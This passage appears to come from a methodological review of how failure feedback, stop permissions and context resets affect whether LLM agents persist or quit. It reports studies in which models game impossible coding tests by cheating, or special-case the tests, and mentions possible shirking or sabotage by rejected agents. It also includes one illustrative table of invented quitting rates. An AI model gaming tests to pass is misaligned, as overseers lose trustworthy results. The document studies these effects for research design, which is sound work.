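| Diagnosis | "It uses 25 twice." | An agent that doesn't know what to fix has less reason to try again |
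| Tone | "This is pathetic." | Emotional text makes an emotional reply more likely |
| Implication | "You're getting closer." | The agent changes its estimate of the next attempt's chances |
| Standing instructions | "You may stop at any time." | The agent may quit before anything has gone wrong |

A study of failure should vary the verdict and keep the other four layers the same at every failure count, or vary them independently of that count. This is hard because one phrase often belongs to several layers. For example, "A child could solve this" is an insult that also implies the task is easy. Standing instructions also include personas, and an agent told that it is calm by nature will probably write calmly whatever happens.

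### A ladder of rejections

An experimenter can add the layers one at a time. Suppose an agent must reach 156 from the numbers 4, 6, 25 and 100, and its answer uses 25 twice.

| Version | Message | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Status: 1 | The verdict as a code |
| 2 | The answer is incorrect. | The verdict in words |
| 3 | The answer is incorrect. It uses 25 twice. | A diagnosis |
| 4 | Version 3, then "The grader sent this message." | A sentence without emotion |
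| 5 | Version 3, then "Thank you for your work." | Kindness |
| 6 | Version 3, then "I expected better of you." | Disappointment |
| 7 | Version 3, then "This is pathetic work." | Contempt |

Comparing versions 5, 6 and 7 with version 4 shows the effect of tone, since all four end with an extra sentence of similar length. Version 1 works only if the instructions define the code, because 1 means failure as a command-line status but "true" in many programming languages. Remarks about the next attempt, such as "You're getting closer", should be a separate factor that the experimenter can combine with any version.

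To check that versions 3 to 7 carry the same information, the experimenter can show each one to fresh copies of the model and have them fill in a short form asking whether the attempt passed, which rule it broke, whether the task can be solved, how likely the next attempt is to succeed, and whether the agent may stop. The answers should match across the five versions, within a margin fixed in advance, while ratings of harshness should differ. If the contemptuous version lowers the estimated chance of success from 30% to 20%, it has changed what the feedback implies as well as its tone. The experimenter should not use these copies in the main runs, because the questions could prompt an agent to think about stopping.

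Two wordings can produce equal success rates on solvable tasks but different behavior on impossible ones, so a pilot on solvable tasks alone is not enough to show that they are equivalent. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the specification, so that a model could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test. It compared four versions of the instructions, which made no statistically significant difference to performance on the original, solvable tasks. On the impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated more than 85% of the time under the two loosest versions and 1% of the time under the strictest.

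The length and detail of the error message barely affected repetition in Gumaan's small models, but this is weak evidence that they don't affect quitting, since a message can affect quitting without changing repetition.

### Harsh and encouraging rejections

Soligo and colleagues varied the tone of the rejections in three-turn conversations about impossible puzzles. The rejections were aggressive ("WRONG! This is pathetic."), disappointed ("I had higher hopes...") or sarcastic ("Truly impressive... not."). The main results combine the three tones into one category, so they can't show whether sarcasm has a different effect from aggression.

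Their other conditions help separate the effect of failure from that of tone. Gemma's distress rose under neutral rejections, so harshness isn't necessary. Its scores stayed flat under neutral replies such as "Continue" and "Go on", which also ask for more work, so the request to keep going is unlikely to have caused the rise. The verdict in the rejections is the most plausible cause, although remarks such as "Think harder" may have contributed.

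Neil Shah (2026), in a follow-up posted on the forum LessWrong, compared feedback tones in Gemma 3 27B. With insults such as "Are you stupid?", frustration scores leveled off earlier and lower than with neutral rejections, and the model tended to blame the user rather than itself. A harsh tone therefore doesn't seem to drive the distress in this model.

Shah also tried encouragement ("Great effort! You're getting closer!") while still telling the model that it was wrong. In the 20-turn math runs, the model could exit by using a command that would supposedly delete it. Encouragement lowered frustration in the early turns and cut use of this command about fourfold. Kindness may not have been responsible, because "You're getting closer" also gives the model a reason to expect success. Testing a kind message without that claim ("Great effort! That's not right.") would separate the effect of kindness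 from that of expecting success.

The runs that lasted to turn 20 under encouragement had a higher mean frustration score than those that lasted under neutral rejection. Shah suggests a pressure-cooker effect, in which positive framing suppresses frustration until it breaks out more violently. Selection could produce the same pattern if the more frustrated runs tend to exit. With neutral rejections, 49% of math runs used the exit by turn 20, and a fourfold cut under encouragement would make that about 12%. If half of all runs would score 9 at turn 20 and half would score 7, whatever the tone, and only high scorers left, the remaining runs would average about 7.0 under neutral rejection and 7.9 under encouragement, even though encouragement made no run more frustrated. A separate set of runs without an exit would help distinguish the two explanations.

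### Reassurance

Soligo and colleagues also tried to calm Gemma with reassuring text, mainly to produce calm responses for training. They put a passage beginning "You're naturally calm and centered when working through problems" before the puzzle. After each rejection, they added a line such as "Stay positive – whether you find a solution or prove it's impossible, both are wins!" In three-turn conversations, the mean frustration score fell from 4.3 to 2. Even so, 10.5% of responses scored 5 or more, a higher share than any model outside the Gemma and Gemini families reached without reassurance.

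The drop shows that wording can more than halve the expressed distress while the model's answers are still rejected, but not that a gentle tone caused the change. The passage before the puzzle also assigns a persona. The line after each rejection raises the possibility that the puzzle is impossible, even though the puzzle came with an assurance that a solution existed. That line also changes the goal by counting a proof of impossibility as a win, so the same rejections amount to less failure.

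The comparison also doesn't show whether reassurance weakens the reaction to rejection. The persona is in place from the first turn, so it could lower every score by the same amount, including scores from before the first rejection. An experimenter could test this by comparing how much frustration rises from the first turn to the third with and without the reassuring text. Four arms (neither addition, the persona only, the added line only, and both) would show which addition matters.

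The 10.5% is some evidence that expressed distress after rejection doesn't depend entirely on an unfriendly setting. Reply length complicates these scores, though, because the judge rates only the most negative expression, and a longer reply has more chances to contain a strong one. Soligo and colleagues suspect this is partly why one attempt to train Gemma to be calmer backfired. After that training, the average reply on the harsh-tone puzzles grew from 447 to 1,074 words. Wording that only makes an agent write longer replies could raise its score in the same way, so a study of tone should report reply length for each version.

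### Sound work sent back

The largest experiment to vary rejection and tone independently is the one that Hall, Imas and Nguyen (2026), in *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, ran with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. They told each agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarize a technical document according to a rubric. Across 3,680 sessions, they crossed four factors:

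- Work. The manager either accepted the summary quickly, with clear and specific feedback, or sent adequate work back for five or six rounds with a vague reply that it "still isn't fully meeting the rubric".
- Pay. The four workers received equal credits, or unequal credits based on performance, on a coin flip, or on a rule that favored a system operated by a human.
- Tone. The manager was respectful and collaborative, or curt and hierarchical.
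- Stakes. The agent either heard nothing about consequences or learned that low performers might be "shut down and replaced".

That makes 32 combinations, averaging 115 sessions each. The agents then answered a survey of political attitudes on a 1-to-7 scale.

The work factor had the main effect on the answers. Agents whose work was repeatedly sent back expressed less belief in the legitimacy of the system, and the largest change was in agreement that society needs radical restructuring. The shifts were small in absolute terms, about 2% to 5% of the scale. In Sonnet, where the effect was strongest, the difference was 0.6 standard deviations. Sonnet also expressed more support for redistribution and labor unions, but the other two models did not. Pay and tone made no large difference. Hall and colleagues report no separate result for the threat of replacement.

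The experiment crossed tone with rejection, so the manager's rudeness can't explain the effect of the work factor. But agents in the rejection arm also wrote more drafts, read a longer transcript and received vaguer feedback, and any of these differences could explain it. The agents may also have noticed that the manager was rejecting good work for no stated reason, and an agent might reasonably think less of a system that does so. An arm in which the manager accepts six summaries in a row would control for most of the extra work. Another arm, with six specific rejections, would separate the effect of rejection from the effect of vague feedback.

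The survey also measured what agents wrote about society, but not whether they would have quit. Hall and colleagues note that agents with such attitudes might shirk or sabotage tasks, and they plan to test this.

### Permission to stop

Standing instructions can greatly change how often agents quit, even before any failure occurs. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* tested 12 models on 144 tasks with ambiguous instructions and potentially harmful tools, such as bank transfers and door locks. One prompt told the agents they could quit whenever they wanted. Another told them they had a responsibility to quit and must do so if, for example, they could not rule out negative consequences.

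| Model | Quit rate when allowed to quit | Quit rate when told when they must |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 34.0% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o | 29.9% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2.8% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.7% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7% | 0.0% |

The tasks were the same under both prompts, and nobody varied the number of earlier failures. If a persistence study used the stronger prompt in its high-failure arm and the weaker one elsewhere, it could report a 38-point difference for Claude 4 Sonnet even if failure had no effect. A harness that adds "you may stop if you are stuck" only after several errors also confounds prompt wording with failure history, though less obviously.

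How a prompt describes the exit can matter too. *The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) offered models a tool to "switch conversation", on the theory that "end the conversation" might scare them away from using it. The results were mixed, and for some models and methods the "end the conversation" wording raised the exit rate. Shah's prompt offered the self-deletion command for use if the model became too frustrated. The offer alone did not prompt its use, because the rate was essentially zero when the user accepted the answers and moved on. But that wording makes every exit look like a report of frustration, even if the model has only concluded that the puzzle has no solution. A persistence study should offer an exit without giving a reason for using it.

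Telling models that a task may be flawed also has large effects. The strictest prompt in *ImpossibleBench* asked models to look for faulty tests and stop if they found any. It also told them not to adapt their code to pass those tests, so the drop in cheating can't be attributed to the first instruction alone. In a separate experiment on larger software projects, models could end the run by asking for human intervention. This option cut cheating from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for o3, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. When models have no acceptable way to stop, their apparent persistence may be largely cheating.

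These studies measure how often agents stop, but a good policy also depends on when they stop. In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 13 agents analyze factory data in stages, where a failed check makes the next analysis invalid. Agents faced the same decision with data that called for continuing and with data that called for stopping or taking another route. One version of the instructions added that a justified early stop counted as complete and that invalid continuation earned no credit. With that version, GPT-6 Astra's rate of correct decisions rose from 23% to 79% at failed checks but fell from 82% to 67% where it should have continued. DeepSeek-v4-pro stayed at 23% at failed checks.

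Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, come closest to testing permission and failure history together. Their agents answered questions with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. At the same step, they compared agents that had judged every result useless with agents that had judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. If accumulated failure drives stopping, the first probability minus the second should be positive. For Qwen3-8B it was −0.06. When they told the model that it could also answer from its own knowledge, the difference fell to −0.32. The model was stopping sooner, but not because of the run of useless results. On questions where the tool would have recovered after three failures, it answered before seeing a single real result 55% of the time. (A negative difference is partly reasonable, since an agent that has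 found something useful has more reason to answer. Answering from memory also means giving up on the tool, not on the question.)

A simple model shows why the distinction matters. With wording w and k failures,

log-odds of quitting = a(w) + b(w)k

Permission to quit can raise a(w), the general readiness to quit, without changing b(w), the effect of each failure. Suppose an agent quits in 5% of runs after one failure and in 15% after eight. If permission adds 1.5 to the log-odds in both cases, the rates become 19% and 44%. The gap grows from 10 to 25 percentage points, although b(w) is the same. A study should therefore report the result in percentage points and log-odds, and should vary the failure count under each version of the instructions. The wording also has to leave enough quitting to measure, since even a doubling of GPT-5's 0.7% quit rate would be hard to detect.

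### Sampling paraphrases

Careful writing can remove obvious hints, but no test can show that a sentence is neutral in every respect. It is better to write many versions of the feedback and instructions and check whether the effect of failure remains when the wording changes.

Peng and colleagues began to test the effect of wording in a preregistered replication with two agents and 32 tasks. They reworded the permission to stop and compared both versions with the plain instructions.

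| Instructions | GPT-6 Astra, correct at failed checks | DeepSeek-v4-pro, correct at failed checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 21% | 19% |
| Permission to stop | 70% | 19% |
| The same permission, paraphrased | 70% | 28% |
| The rule stated without permission | 33% | 44% |

Astra's 49-point gain is clearly not due to one particular phrase. DeepSeek's 9-point gain under the paraphrase is uncertain, with an interval from −6 to +26. For DeepSeek, stating the rule that an analysis must not follow a failed check worked better than giving permission. For Astra, stating that rule cut correct continuation from 81% to 40%. An experimenter who tested only one text on one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

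Two wordings are too few to estimate how much an effect varies. Researchers should treat wording as a random factor, meaning that the versions in the experiment are a sample from the many that they could have used. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true failure effect across wordings, W the number of wordings and N the total number of runs in each arm. If p₁ and p₂ are the quitting rates in the two arms, the standard error of the average failure effect is roughly

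SE = √[σ²/W + (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))/N]

Extra runs shrink only the second term. Suppose that quitting rises from 10% to 25% with more failures, that σ is 10 points and that each arm has 1,000 runs. The standard error is 10.1 points with one wording, but spreading the same runs over 20 wordings reduces it to 2.8. A researcher who used one wording would not notice the problem, because σ can't be estimated from a single wording. The usual formula, which leaves out σ, would give a standard error of 1.7 points and make the result look more precise than it is.

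Several people and several models should write the versions, preferably without knowing the hypothesis, because twenty near-synonyms from one language model would be a poor sample of possible wordings. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, for example, the stronger prompt came from a researcher who knew nothing about the benchmark. The experimenter then discards versions that fail the information check and uses each remaining version at every failure count.

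A run with eight failures needs eight messages. Sending the same message eight times adds repetition, and drawing each message from the whole pool makes it impossible to tell which writer's style mattered. One solution is to have each writer supply a set of eight messages and to use one writer's set in each run. The set then counts as the wording in the formula.

A result that holds across a sample of wordings is stronger evidence than one from a single supposedly neutral sentence, because an explanation that depends on a particular phrase would have to hold for all the others too. If quitting rises with the failure count after polite, curt and purely technical rejections alike, tone is an unlikely cause. The versions share the verdict and anything an agent can reasonably infer from it, such as that the next attempt will probably fail too.

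Some wordings can still differ from the average. If the effects follow a normal distribution with a mean of 15 points and a σ of 10, about 1 wording in 15 would show no rise in quitting or even a fall. Researchers should publish the result for each wording so that readers can see whether the exceptions share a tone, an implication or a writer.

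## Restarting, deleting or summarizing the history

Researchers can also test whether a history of failures matters by removing it. Suppose an agent quits in 30% of runs after eight failures, but in only 10% when the harness deletes everything and starts the agent on the task again. This difference alone doesn't show that the failures had discouraged the agent, because the restart also shortened its context.

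Recovery after a reset doesn't show why the agent had stopped persisting. If a model carries nothing from one call to the next except its context, any state that the failures produced has to come from that text, so deleting the text also deletes the state. An agent that was discouraged, an agent that was copying its old replies and an agent that was lost in a long transcript would all recover, and their later behavior wouldn't show which was which. Resets are more useful for measuring how much of the effect comes from the files the agent changed, because the experimenter can delete the transcript and either keep those files or restore them.

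### What each operation keeps

Developers use "restart" and "reset" loosely, so a study has to state exactly what it removed.

| Operation | Agent's earlier actions | Results of those actions | Changed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | Gone | Gone | Back to the original |
| Context reset | Gone | Gone | Still there |
| Deleting failed turns | Only successful ones remain | Only successful ones remain | Usually still there |
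| Hiding old tool outputs | Still there | Placeholders instead of old ones | Still there |
| Written summary | A description instead of old ones | A description instead of old ones | Still there |

A sliding window drops old turns entirely, so it works as a gradual context reset. One such window kept a Gemma model accurate for longer on running sums.

After a clean restart or a context reset, the agent has no transcript, so a difference between the two must come from the files. Suppose agents quit after their next failure in 30% of runs if they simply continue, in 18% after a context reset and in 10% after a clean restart. The difference between continuing and restarting then splits into two parts:

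30 − 10 = (30 − 18) + (18 − 10)

The files account for 8 of the 20 points, perhaps because half-finished edits make the task harder. The transcript accounts for the other 12, but a reset can't separate the effects of the failed actions, the feedback that they failed, the agent's commentary, the number of turns and the context length.

The split works only if the new context contains no trace of the old one. Coding agents often leave notes, logs and commit messages behind, and an agent that opens a file called "attempt_8_notes" learns about its earlier failures from that text. The experimenter should search the files for such traces and check the raw request for any memory that the harness adds automatically.

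A fourth arm could keep the transcript but restore the files to their original state. The agent would then need a message saying that the files were restored. Otherwise, it would act on false information about its environment, which changed behavior considerably in the database experiments by Pakhomov and colleagues.

### Retries and task difficulty

Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, proposes a mathematical model of what happens when a failed attempt stays in the context. A task consists of T steps, all of which must succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability ε₀. After a failed attempt, the context is "contaminated" and each step fails with a higher probability, ε₁. The chances of success on a first attempt and on a later one are

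p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T and p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

and the chance of succeeding within K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K − 1)

Yang applied the model to a coding agent's results on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source software projects. The agent resolved 76.1% of the issues on its first attempt and 81.2% within three attempts. If all three attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the three-attempt rate would be 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%, which is 17.4 percentage points too high. To match the observed 81.2%, each later attempt must have an 11.3% chance of success. With eight steps per task, the per-step error rates are 0.034 before a failure and 0.239 after one, a ratio of 7.1.

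The model's match to the data, within 0.001, is not evidence for the model, because one of its two success probabilities comes directly from the first figure and Yang chose the other to reproduce the second. The ratio also depends on the assumed number of steps per task. It would be 3.7 with one step and 7.8 with 50.

A bigger problem is that the three attempts may not have shared a context. Yang describes them as "same context", but the figures come from Verdent, the company behind the agent. Its *SWE-bench Verified Technical Report* mentions only "three consecutive attempts on the same issue" and does not state whether later attempts could see earlier ones. If each attempt started fresh, the ratio of 7.1 does not reflect contamination.

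Differences in task difficulty can produce the same shortfall. Suppose the agent has a 93.7% chance per attempt of resolving each of 81.2% of the issues, and no chance of resolving the rest. One attempt then resolves 76.1% of the issues and three independent attempts resolve 81.2%, as observed. The second and third attempts add little because most of the remaining issues are impossible for this agent.

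In Yang's comparison data, two other agents, USEagent and OpenHands, made up to five fresh attempts at each task, so earlier failures could not affect later attempts. Their success rates still fell 37.2 and 34.9 points short of the rates expected if attempts were independent, and Yang attributes those gaps to task difficulty. If that is right, difficulty can also cause a 17-point gap without any contamination.

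Yang also proves that clearing the context before a retry always helps. The proof assumes that the error rate is higher after a failure, so it isn't evidence that failure raises the error rate.

To measure contamination directly, an experimenter could take tasks on which the first attempt failed, restore the files, and randomly choose whether to include the first attempt in the context of the second. Both arms would then contain the same tasks, so task difficulty would not explain a difference between them. Small code models lost 6.1 points when shown their own failed program, far less than a drop from 76% to 11%.

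### A fresh context with the old files

Jain and Vedam (2026), in *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, tested a context reset. GPT-5.6 Luna worked on four hard issues from SymPy, a mathematics library, with 20 runs per arm and at most 60 model calls per run. In the ordinary arm, a run ended if the agent sent three replies in a row that the harness couldn't read. In the reset arm, after three such replies in a row, the harness deleted the conversation but kept every file. It then gave a new copy of the model the original issue and a short summary of which files had changed.

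Format failures ended 90% of the ordinary runs and none of the reset runs. However, successes fell from one to zero, and the average cost rose by 56.7% because every reset run used all its calls.

The ordinary runs were far shorter than the runs with resets because the harness ended them, so the difference in length doesn't show that the reset made agents more persistent. No agent in the ordinary runs had decided to quit. The fall from 90% to zero is also partly built into the design, since the event that ended an ordinary run triggered a new context in a run with resets. A study of persistence should count runs that the harness ended separately, as it does with runs that hit a step limit.

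Jain and Vedam conclude that a stale conversation is not enough to explain why the agents failed, but their data support only a weak version of this claim. The same model had failed all 20 earlier attempts at these four issues with a limit of 30 calls, and it succeeded once in 20 more attempts with a limit of 60, so even a perfect reset could hardly have raised success much above that level. No arm restored the files after the format failure, so the experiment also can't show whether the old edits hindered the agents.

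*Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* provides a better comparison of restarts with and without the old file edits. In it, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) trained a small monitor to stop coding runs that looked likely to fail. Qwen3.6-27B resolved 66.6% of the test issues without the monitor, 66.8% when stopped runs restarted from scratch, and 71.8% when the new runs could also inspect and apply the old edits.

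The old edits therefore added 5 points, at least when the agent was free to ignore them. However, the prompt that offered the edits described them as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt, so only those agents learned that an earlier attempt had not succeeded. A third arm could mention the stopped attempt without offering its edits, to separate the effect of the edits from the effect of knowing about the attempt.

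The deleted transcripts may have done harm even though the gain was only 0.2 points. The monitor's setting allowed it to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, or roughly 17 in every 100 runs overall. Each of those that failed the second time canceled out a success gained by restarting a run that would have failed.

### Restarts change more than memory

Restarting can help an agent even if past failures have no effect on its behavior. Suppose half of all runs begin with a plan that works almost immediately and half with a plan that never works. Any run still going after a few steps has the bad plan. Restarting it draws a new plan with a 50% chance of working, so the success rate rises.

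Restarting can also cut off slow work that would have succeeded. Jain and Vedam used recorded runs on seven SymPy issues to calculate what would happen if the harness restarted the agent after 16 calls, with a total budget of 30 calls. GPT-5.6 Luna usually succeeded early, and its success rate would rise from 82.9% to 85.1%, though the entire gain came from one failed run on one issue. DeepSeek V4 Flash made most of its successful fixes after call 16, and its success rate would fall from 68.6% to 26.3%.

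These results concern success, but the same problem affects quitting. An agent that has chosen a hopeless plan may quit because of the plan, and a restart removes the plan along with the failures. One solution is to keep the agent's opening turns in both arms and delete the later turns from only one. Both arms then start from the same plan, but only one contains the failed attempts to carry it out.

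### Deleting only the failed turns

In Gumaan's decomposition, copying accounted for most of the rise in repeat probability, so deleting the failed call seems likely to reduce repetition. The last experiment in *Feedback That Backfires* tested this with six harnesses that each handled failed calls differently. Qwen2.5-0.5B chose its own actions on 24 office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The model always chose the most probable next token, so its output was deterministic.

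| What the harness did with a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Runs that ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept it with its error message | 42% | 31% | 29% |
| Kept it and told the model not to repeat failed calls | 58% | 24% | 17% |
| Put a description in its place | 33% | 16% | 8% |
| Deleted it | 33% | 80% | 67% |
| Kept it but blocked the model from writing it again | 42% | 8% | 12% |
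| Put a description in its place and blocked the call | 33% | 7% | 4% |

(The paper's discussion at one point has the description raising success and the instruction raising repetition. The measured rates above show the opposite.)

Deletion led to by far the most repetition. It returned the model to the context that had produced the failed call, and a deterministic model given the same context writes the same call again. The 80% repetition rate is close to the maximum. An agent that completes one step, fails at the next and then repeats that call until its six steps run out makes five failed calls, four of which (80%) are repeats. A third of the runs succeeded and two thirds ended in a loop, so every unsuccessful run seems to have looped.

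Blocking the failed text prevented exact repeats but did not make the model change its approach. In one run, the model kept the same invalid call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. Even the measure that sorts arguments counts this as a new call, so researchers studying strategy switching should read a sample of such "changes" before counting them.

The effect of deletion on quitting follows from the same reasoning. Let C be the context before the first failure. If the harness deletes each failed turn, and the failure has changed nothing else that the agent can see, then the hazard of quitting is

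h(k) = P(quit | C)

after every failure. It can't rise with k because the agent is always in the position of never having failed. With deterministic decoding the hazard is zero, since the agent chose to make the call in this context and will choose it every time. Such an agent looks perfectly persistent, but only because it never finds out that it has failed.

With random sampling, each attempt after a deletion is a new draw, and repeats become less common. The deletion arm then works as a check on the harness. If the hazard rises with k even though the harness deletes every failed turn, the agent is still getting information about the failures from another source, such as a changed file or a step counter.

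When a history mixes failures with successes, deleting the failed turns also leaves an unbroken record of success, which may itself encourage the agent to persist. Replacing the failed turns with neutral ones avoids this.

### Hidden outputs, summaries and longer runs

Harnesses that shorten long transcripts usually do so to save money, but shortening can also change how long agents keep working. In *The Complexity Trap*, Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of shortening transcripts on SWE-bench Verified, using the open-source coding harness SWE-agent. The first replaced every tool output more than ten turns old with a placeholder and kept the agent's reasoning and actions in full. The second used a model to summarize 21 turns at a time, together with any previous summary, and left the latest ten turns unchanged.

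Gemini 2.5 Flash ran for an average of 52 turns with summaries, 44 with old outputs hidden and 50 with the transcript untouched. Summaries also lengthened Qwen3-Coder 480B's runs by 15% compared with the untouched transcript. Lindenbauer and colleagues suggest that summaries obscure signs of failure that would otherwise have led the agent to stop.

If that is right, reports of failure make agents stop sooner, and removing those reports makes agents persist longer. But the experiment did not test this explanation, because no arm varied the information about failure in the summaries. Hiding old outputs also removes signs of failure, such as failed test results, but it shortened Gemini's runs. The explanation could still hold if agents mostly learn about old failures from their own earlier remarks, which hiding leaves in place. In Qwen3-32B without thinking, the order was reversed, and hiding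 old outputs lengthened the runs by 13%.

Runs with summaries may be longer for other reasons. A summary may leave out details that the agent then has to look up again. It also frees up space, which matters for models that wrap up early near their context limit, though probably not for Gemini, whose window holds a million tokens. Coding runs usually end when the agent submits a solution, so a longer run may contain more useful work. Gemini's success rate was 36.0% with summaries and 32.8% with the untouched transcript.

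Even a transcript that researchers leave unedited can omit failures. SWE-agent removes retries caused by syntax errors from the history by default, while OpenHands, another coding harness, keeps them. Two studies that describe their baseline as "full history" could therefore show their agents different numbers of failures.

Later work on search agents found that hiding old outputs usually makes runs longer. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Masking Stale Observations Helps Search Agents*, tested models with 4 to 284 billion parameters and kept only the five latest sets of search results visible. Agents made more tool calls in nearly every setting, up to 92 more per question. The effect on accuracy ranged from a gain of 11.7 points to a loss of 4.8. The gains were largest when a model of middling ability used a good search engine, and they mostly disappeared in models that already did well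 without masking.

An agent that can no longer see an old result may have to search for it again, so the extra calls are not clear evidence of greater persistence. The harness also kept error messages, such as those about malformed requests, visible however old they were. As ordinary results disappeared, errors made up a growing share of what remained. Researchers who used this harness to study persistence would unintentionally change the failure history, because it would remove many of the agent's successes and keep its failures.

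### Records and lessons

A written summary can add conclusions as well as remove text. If a transcript contains three failed attempts to repair a parser, the summarizer might write that the parser can't be repaired. An agent that reads this summary has a reason to quit that wasn't in the transcript.

*More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on a series of tasks while they kept full records of earlier tasks, written lessons drawn from those records, or both. Averaged over three benchmarks and three models, agents solved 53.5% of new tasks with the records, 49.0% with the lessons and 49.3% with both. They did best, at 59.9%, with a system that stored only records and decided for each task whether to write temporary guidance from them.

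These agents carried memory from one task to another, so the figures do not show how a summary affects repeated attempts at the same task. They are still a good reason not to treat a summary as a shorter transcript. A small test on 30 AppWorld tasks varied only the content of the guidance. Agents solved 23% of the tasks with no guidance, 40% with a correct rule and 20% with an incorrect rule of the same scope.

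The paper also describes how a mistaken lesson can return after it is deleted. The lesson shapes the agent's actions, the harness records those actions, and a model later draws the same lesson from the record. The evidence for this cycle is only correlational. Rolling summaries provide a more direct route, because each new summary takes in the last one. A statement that a task is hopeless could be passed on long after the attempts behind it have dropped out of the history.

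In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues avoid text summaries because they noticed that long ones tied the new attempt to the faulty reasoning of the old one. Experiments on failure history should therefore not let a model write the summaries freely. A model that summarizes eight failures will probably write a longer, gloomier summary with stronger conclusions than one that summarizes two.

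### Summaries that differ only in the failure count

A summary written from a template can use the same number of tokens to report two failures or eight, which separates the failure count from context length without filler. The following procedure also keeps every summary true.

1. Ask the agent for eight different solutions to one task, without telling it how any of them did. Choose tasks on which all eight fail, and check this with a grader that the agent can't run.
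2. Restore the files, so that no half-finished work or revealing file name remains, and copy this state for every arm.
3. Delete the transcript. In its place, put a summary with the task, its requirements, the state of the files and one status line.
4. In each arm, have the harness officially grade a different number of the solutions, chosen at random, and report the result in the status line.
5. Let the agent choose between another attempt and a quit action, with no counter of steps or attempts.

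As with neutral acknowledgements, the agent should know in advance that the choice of what to grade is random. The quitting rates in this table are invented.

| Status line | What the agent learns | Quitting rate |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions: 8. Graded: 8. Failed: 8. | Eight failures | 26% |
| Solutions: 8. Graded: 2. Failed: 2. | Two failures | 18% |
| Solutions: 8. Graded: 0. Failed: 0. | Earlier work, no known failures | 10% |
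| Folders: 8. Links: 0. Archives: 0. | Nothing about earlier work | 9% |

All the arms branch off from the same eight solutions, so the task difficulty and the quality of the earlier work are the same in each. Comparing the last two rows shows that learning about earlier work adds 1 point. The first two reported failures add 8 points and the next six add another 8, which would suggest that the agent reacts more strongly to the first few failures than to later ones. Without the row for two failures, an experimenter could not tell whether the agent was reacting to the number of failures or to any mention of failure.

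The status lines, like any other feedback, need equal token counts and several wordings. A list of the methods the agent has tried is best left out at first, because agents in the ungraded arm could take it to mean that those methods did not work. If the study needs such a list, it should be identical in every arm.

To test whether the summaries leak the failure history, experimenters can remove the status line from each one, show it to fresh copies of the model, and ask how many earlier solutions failed. The answers should not differ between arms. Summaries that follow a strict template are identical once the status line is removed, so they pass automatically. The test matters mainly when a model has written the summary and the experimenter has edited out the failures, because a remaining phrase such as "the only remaining option" can still reveal a long run of failures.

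The template leaves out the agent's commentary, so the procedure estimates a direct effect of reported failure. To measure the effect of the rest of the transcript, the experimenter can add an arm that keeps all eight solutions in full, each followed by its failing grade. The right comparison is the summary that reports eight failures, padded with neutral text to match that arm's length and number of turns.

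## Testing whether the agent is drawing a sensible conclusion from its failures

Even when transcripts match in length, wording and failed text, agents may quit more often after eight reported failures than after two. This would show that the reported failures affect quitting, but not why, since the agents may have rightly concluded that the task is hopeless. To test whether failures also affect quitting in some other way, an experimenter has to change what they imply about the next attempt's chance of success.

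### How far four failures should lower an agent's hopes

Suppose that 80% of tasks of some kind are solvable, and that each attempt at a solvable task has an independent 50% chance of success. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a task is solvable after n failures is

P(solvable | n failures) = (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ) / (0.8 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.2)

After four failures, 0.8 × 0.5⁴ is 0.05, so the probability is 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. The chance that the next attempt works is half of that, so it falls from 40% before the first attempt to 10% after the fourth failure.

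An agent should stop when its chance of success no longer justifies the resources another attempt would use. If each attempt uses resources worth 15% of the value of success, the fourth attempt is worth making because it has a 17% chance of working, but the fifth is not. An agent that follows this rule never quits after any of the first three failures and always quits after the fourth. Across many tasks where that 15% figure varies, its hazard of quitting rises gradually with the failure count, as it would for an agent discouraged by failure.

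The calculation assumes the attempts are independent. If an agent makes the same call four times to a tool that always responds the same way, the last three failures add no information, so the probability should stay at 0.67, its value after one failure. The probability should also depend on who failed and why.

| Source of the four failures | Probability that the task is solvable | Chance that the agent's next attempt works |
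|---|---|---|
| The agent's own independent attempts | 0.20 | 10% |
| One call, repeated four times | 0.67 | 33%, with a new method |
| Another agent of equal ability | 0.20 | 10% |
| A weaker agent, with a 10% chance per attempt | 0.72 | 36% |
| An outage that is now over | 0.80 | 40% |
| The agent's own attempts at a task that its copies solve half the time | 1.00 | 50% |

An agent that draws sensible conclusions should be about equally ready to quit in the first and third rows, and much less ready in the last two.

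### Yoked dogs and Church's objection

Animal psychologists have long tried to separate the effect of bad outcomes from the effect of having no control over them. In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) gave eight dogs 64 electric shocks in a harness. Each dog could end a shock by pressing a panel with its head. Eight other dogs were a yoked control, meaning that their shocks lasted as long as the first group's, but pressing their panels had no effect. A third group of eight received no shocks.

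A day later, the dogs could escape shock in a different box by jumping over a barrier. Six of the eight yoked dogs failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials, compared with one of the unshocked dogs and none of the dogs that had been able to end their shocks.

Seligman and Maier concluded that the yoked dogs had learned that nothing they did affected the shock, and that they expected the same in the new box. This became known as learned helplessness. In this original interpretation, the dogs gave up because they took a conclusion that was correct for the harness and applied it to the new box, where it was false.

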